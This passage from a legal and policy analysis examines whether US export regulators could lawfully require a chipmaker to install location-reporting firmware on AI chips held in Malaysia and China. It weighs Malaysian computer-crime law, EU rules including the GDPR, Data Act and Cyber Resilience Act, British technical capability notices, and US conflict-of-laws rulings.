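Malaysia has no dispute over American export controls comparable to China's, but its Computer Crimes Act 1997 makes it an offence to do anything one knows will cause an unauthorised modification of a computer's contents. The Act covers temporary changes and applies to foreigners acting from abroad if the computer is in Malaysia. A basic offence carries up to seven years in prison. Malaysian ministers have been preparing a new cybercrime law to replace the Act, so the wording may change.

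As under the American hacking law, the owner's consent authorises the change. A data centre that knowingly installs location firmware has consented, even if it did so to get more chips. But an order from BIS to Nvidia is not consent by the data centre. The most likely offence would be hiding the feature in a security update or installing it through a remote support connection.

EU law gives much the same result. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally altering data or seriously hindering a computer system "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. An action is without right if the owner has not authorised it and national law does not permit it. Quietly adding a feature that replies to location checks might count as minor, but slowing a data centre to 1% of its speed would not. A German prosecutor would have no reason to treat a US regulation as permission.

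The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects information about identifiable people, so it would not cover a report showing only that a chip is near Dublin. Reports that also carried administrators' names, customers' internet addresses or usage logs could include personal data. If they did, the maker would need a legal basis for collecting that data and another for sending it to the United States. Under the GDPR, a foreign agency's demand is not enough by itself.

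The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. A location report might not conflict with either. The EU also has a blocking statute from 1996 that forbids European companies from complying with certain US laws, but it covers only listed laws, which concern Cuba and Iran and do not include ECRA.

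### When two governments give opposite commands

American courts do not automatically excuse a company because another country's law forbids what they have ordered. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), French aircraft makers being sued over a crash in Iowa argued that French law barred them from handing over evidence. The Supreme Court held that American courts have the power to order evidence handed over despite such a law. Judges instead weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether it is available another way, and what each country has at stake.

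When a US order conflicts with foreign law, US courts weigh the two countries' interests, and a company can lose even if the foreign law is clear. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt findings against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. Each bank faced a fine of $50,000 a day. The banks said Chinese law required the United States to request the records through a treaty process, but the judges accepted the US government's view that the process did not work well enough.

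A good-faith attempt to comply can reduce the penalty. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company tried to produce bank records but could not produce them all without breaking Swiss law. The Supreme Court said that a judge could demand the records but should not have dismissed the company's case over those it could not supply. A chipmaker that asked Beijing for an exemption and was refused would be in a better position than one that never asked.

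These cases are about handing over records, and an activation order would require a maker to do more than that. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, a summary that judges often consult, says that a state generally may not require a person to do something in another state that the other state's law prohibits. This principle would give a maker little protection against an order to write and sign firmware, since its engineers would do that in California, but considerable protection if BIS ordered it to install the firmware on servers in Malaysia without the owner's agreement.

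American judges decide for themselves what a foreign law requires. In a price-fixing case against Chinese makers of vitamin C, China's Commerce Ministry told the court that Chinese law had compelled the companies to fix prices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that judges should give such a statement respectful consideration without treating it as conclusive. An appeals court later dismissed the case after concluding that Chinese law did compel the conduct. A vague warning from a Chinese official would help Nvidia much less in court than a published order under Decree 835.

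If US officials ran the update themselves, other countries could also object under international law. A state may regulate some conduct abroad, but it may not carry out law enforcement on another state's territory without consent. Governments disagree about when changing a computer remotely violates this rule. Having a private chipmaker send the update would make the US government's role less visible, but the Malaysian government, for example, would see little difference.

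### Britain's technical capability notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary require a telecommunications operator to build a capability it lacks, so that it can help when officials later obtain a warrant or other authorisation. This order, called a technical capability notice, can require the operator to remove encryption it applied itself. The Home Secretary must consult the operator, consider cost and technical feasibility, and find the notice necessary and proportionate. An independent judicial commissioner must also approve it. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission.

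The best-known notice went to Apple. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly told the company to provide access to the encrypted iCloud backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain that month instead of building a way in, and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep even the bare details of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data.

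The US government objected to a foreign government making an American company weaken products that Americans use. Malaysia could raise the same objection if a US activation order changed Malaysian computers.

A notice would apply more readily to a cloud company than to a chipmaker. The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to include many firms that store or carry people's data, but a company that sells processors and publishes drivers does neither. Nvidia might qualify as an operator through its own cloud services, but that would not obviously make every chip it had sold part of a telecommunications system.

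A notice must also serve its purpose, which is to prepare an operator to help with lawful access to communications and other information. It might therefore support a capability to report the location of a server under investigation, but it could not easily support a standing duty to report every chip to an export agency. It could not support a kill switch, because the related warrants for interfering with equipment are for obtaining information, not disabling machines.

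The minister can give a notice to a company outside Britain and require it to act abroad. But while British courts can issue injunctions against foreign companies over notices about interception or communications data, they can't do so over notices about interfering with equipment, the category closest to changing a chip's firmware. An American maker could also withdraw the affected product from Britain, as Apple did.

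### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for almost all products that connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, including AI chips and the servers that contain them. The Act came into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, including for products they sold earlier. The main security requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

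From then on, national authorities can investigate a product they think presents a significant cybersecurity risk. If it breaks the rules, they can order the responsible company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. They can also act against some products that meet all the rules but still endanger, for example, health or essential services. A maker that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

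An authority could therefore make Nvidia fix a flaw in chips already installed in Europe. It could not plausibly order location reporting, because a chip is not insecure just because it doesn't report its location. An order to activate a security feature, such as stricter checks against old firmware, would fit the Act much better. But chips put on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards.

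That exception could apply to chips modified under a US activation order. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. New firmware that answered outside servers might do either, which would bring an old chip under the Act for the first time. The chip would then have to protect its programs and settings against changes its user had not authorised, and collect only the data it needed for its intended purpose. Where technically feasible, the maker would also have to supply security updates separately from updates that add functions, so it could not bundle location reporting with urgent fixes. If the reporting channel had a serious flaw, a European authority could order the maker to correct it, even though an American authority had ordered the channel installed.

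When the maker is American, the authority can address its order to the maker, any representative it has appointed in the EU, or the importer. An importer can stop selling chips and help recall them, but it cannot sign firmware. The EU would have to rely on Nvidia's wish to keep selling in Europe, just as BIS relies on the Malaysian company's wish to keep buying.

### The chips in Malaysia and in China

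If a US statute authorised the order, BIS could require the chipmaker to write, sign and publish location firmware for the 30,000 chips in Malaysia without asking anyone to break Malaysian law. The cloud company could lawfully install the firmware and let the chips reply to landmark servers. Privacy law would be a minor concern as long as the reports contained only a chip's identity and the timing of its reply. Neither the chipmaker nor BIS could lawfully install the firmware on the cloud company's machines against its wishes.

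BIS could probably get location reports from most of those chips, because the company is likely to want more of them. If the company refused, an American penalty would be hard to collect in Malaysia. Washington would do better to ask the Malaysian government to impose the reporting duty. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, and location reports would help it enforce that rule. A Malaysian order would need a basis in Malaysian law, but a local court could enforce it against the owner.

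US law might let BIS direct the maker to sign an update for the 10,000 smuggled chips in China and license the maker to send it despite General Prohibition Ten. The maker would then face penalties under Chinese law if the Justice Ministry condemned the order, and anyone in China who passed the results to BIS without approval would risk a fine. The maker might accept the risk of penalties more readily now than in 2025 because it has no current plans to ship licensed Hopper chips to China.

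The chips' holders could still refuse the update, and a Chinese regulator would be more likely to approve of the refusal than to punish it. Hiding the feature in a routine driver might work on some careless holders for a few days. It would also affect the Chinese companies that bought H200s under US licences and use the same drivers, and it would confirm the Cyberspace Administration's allegations about the H20.
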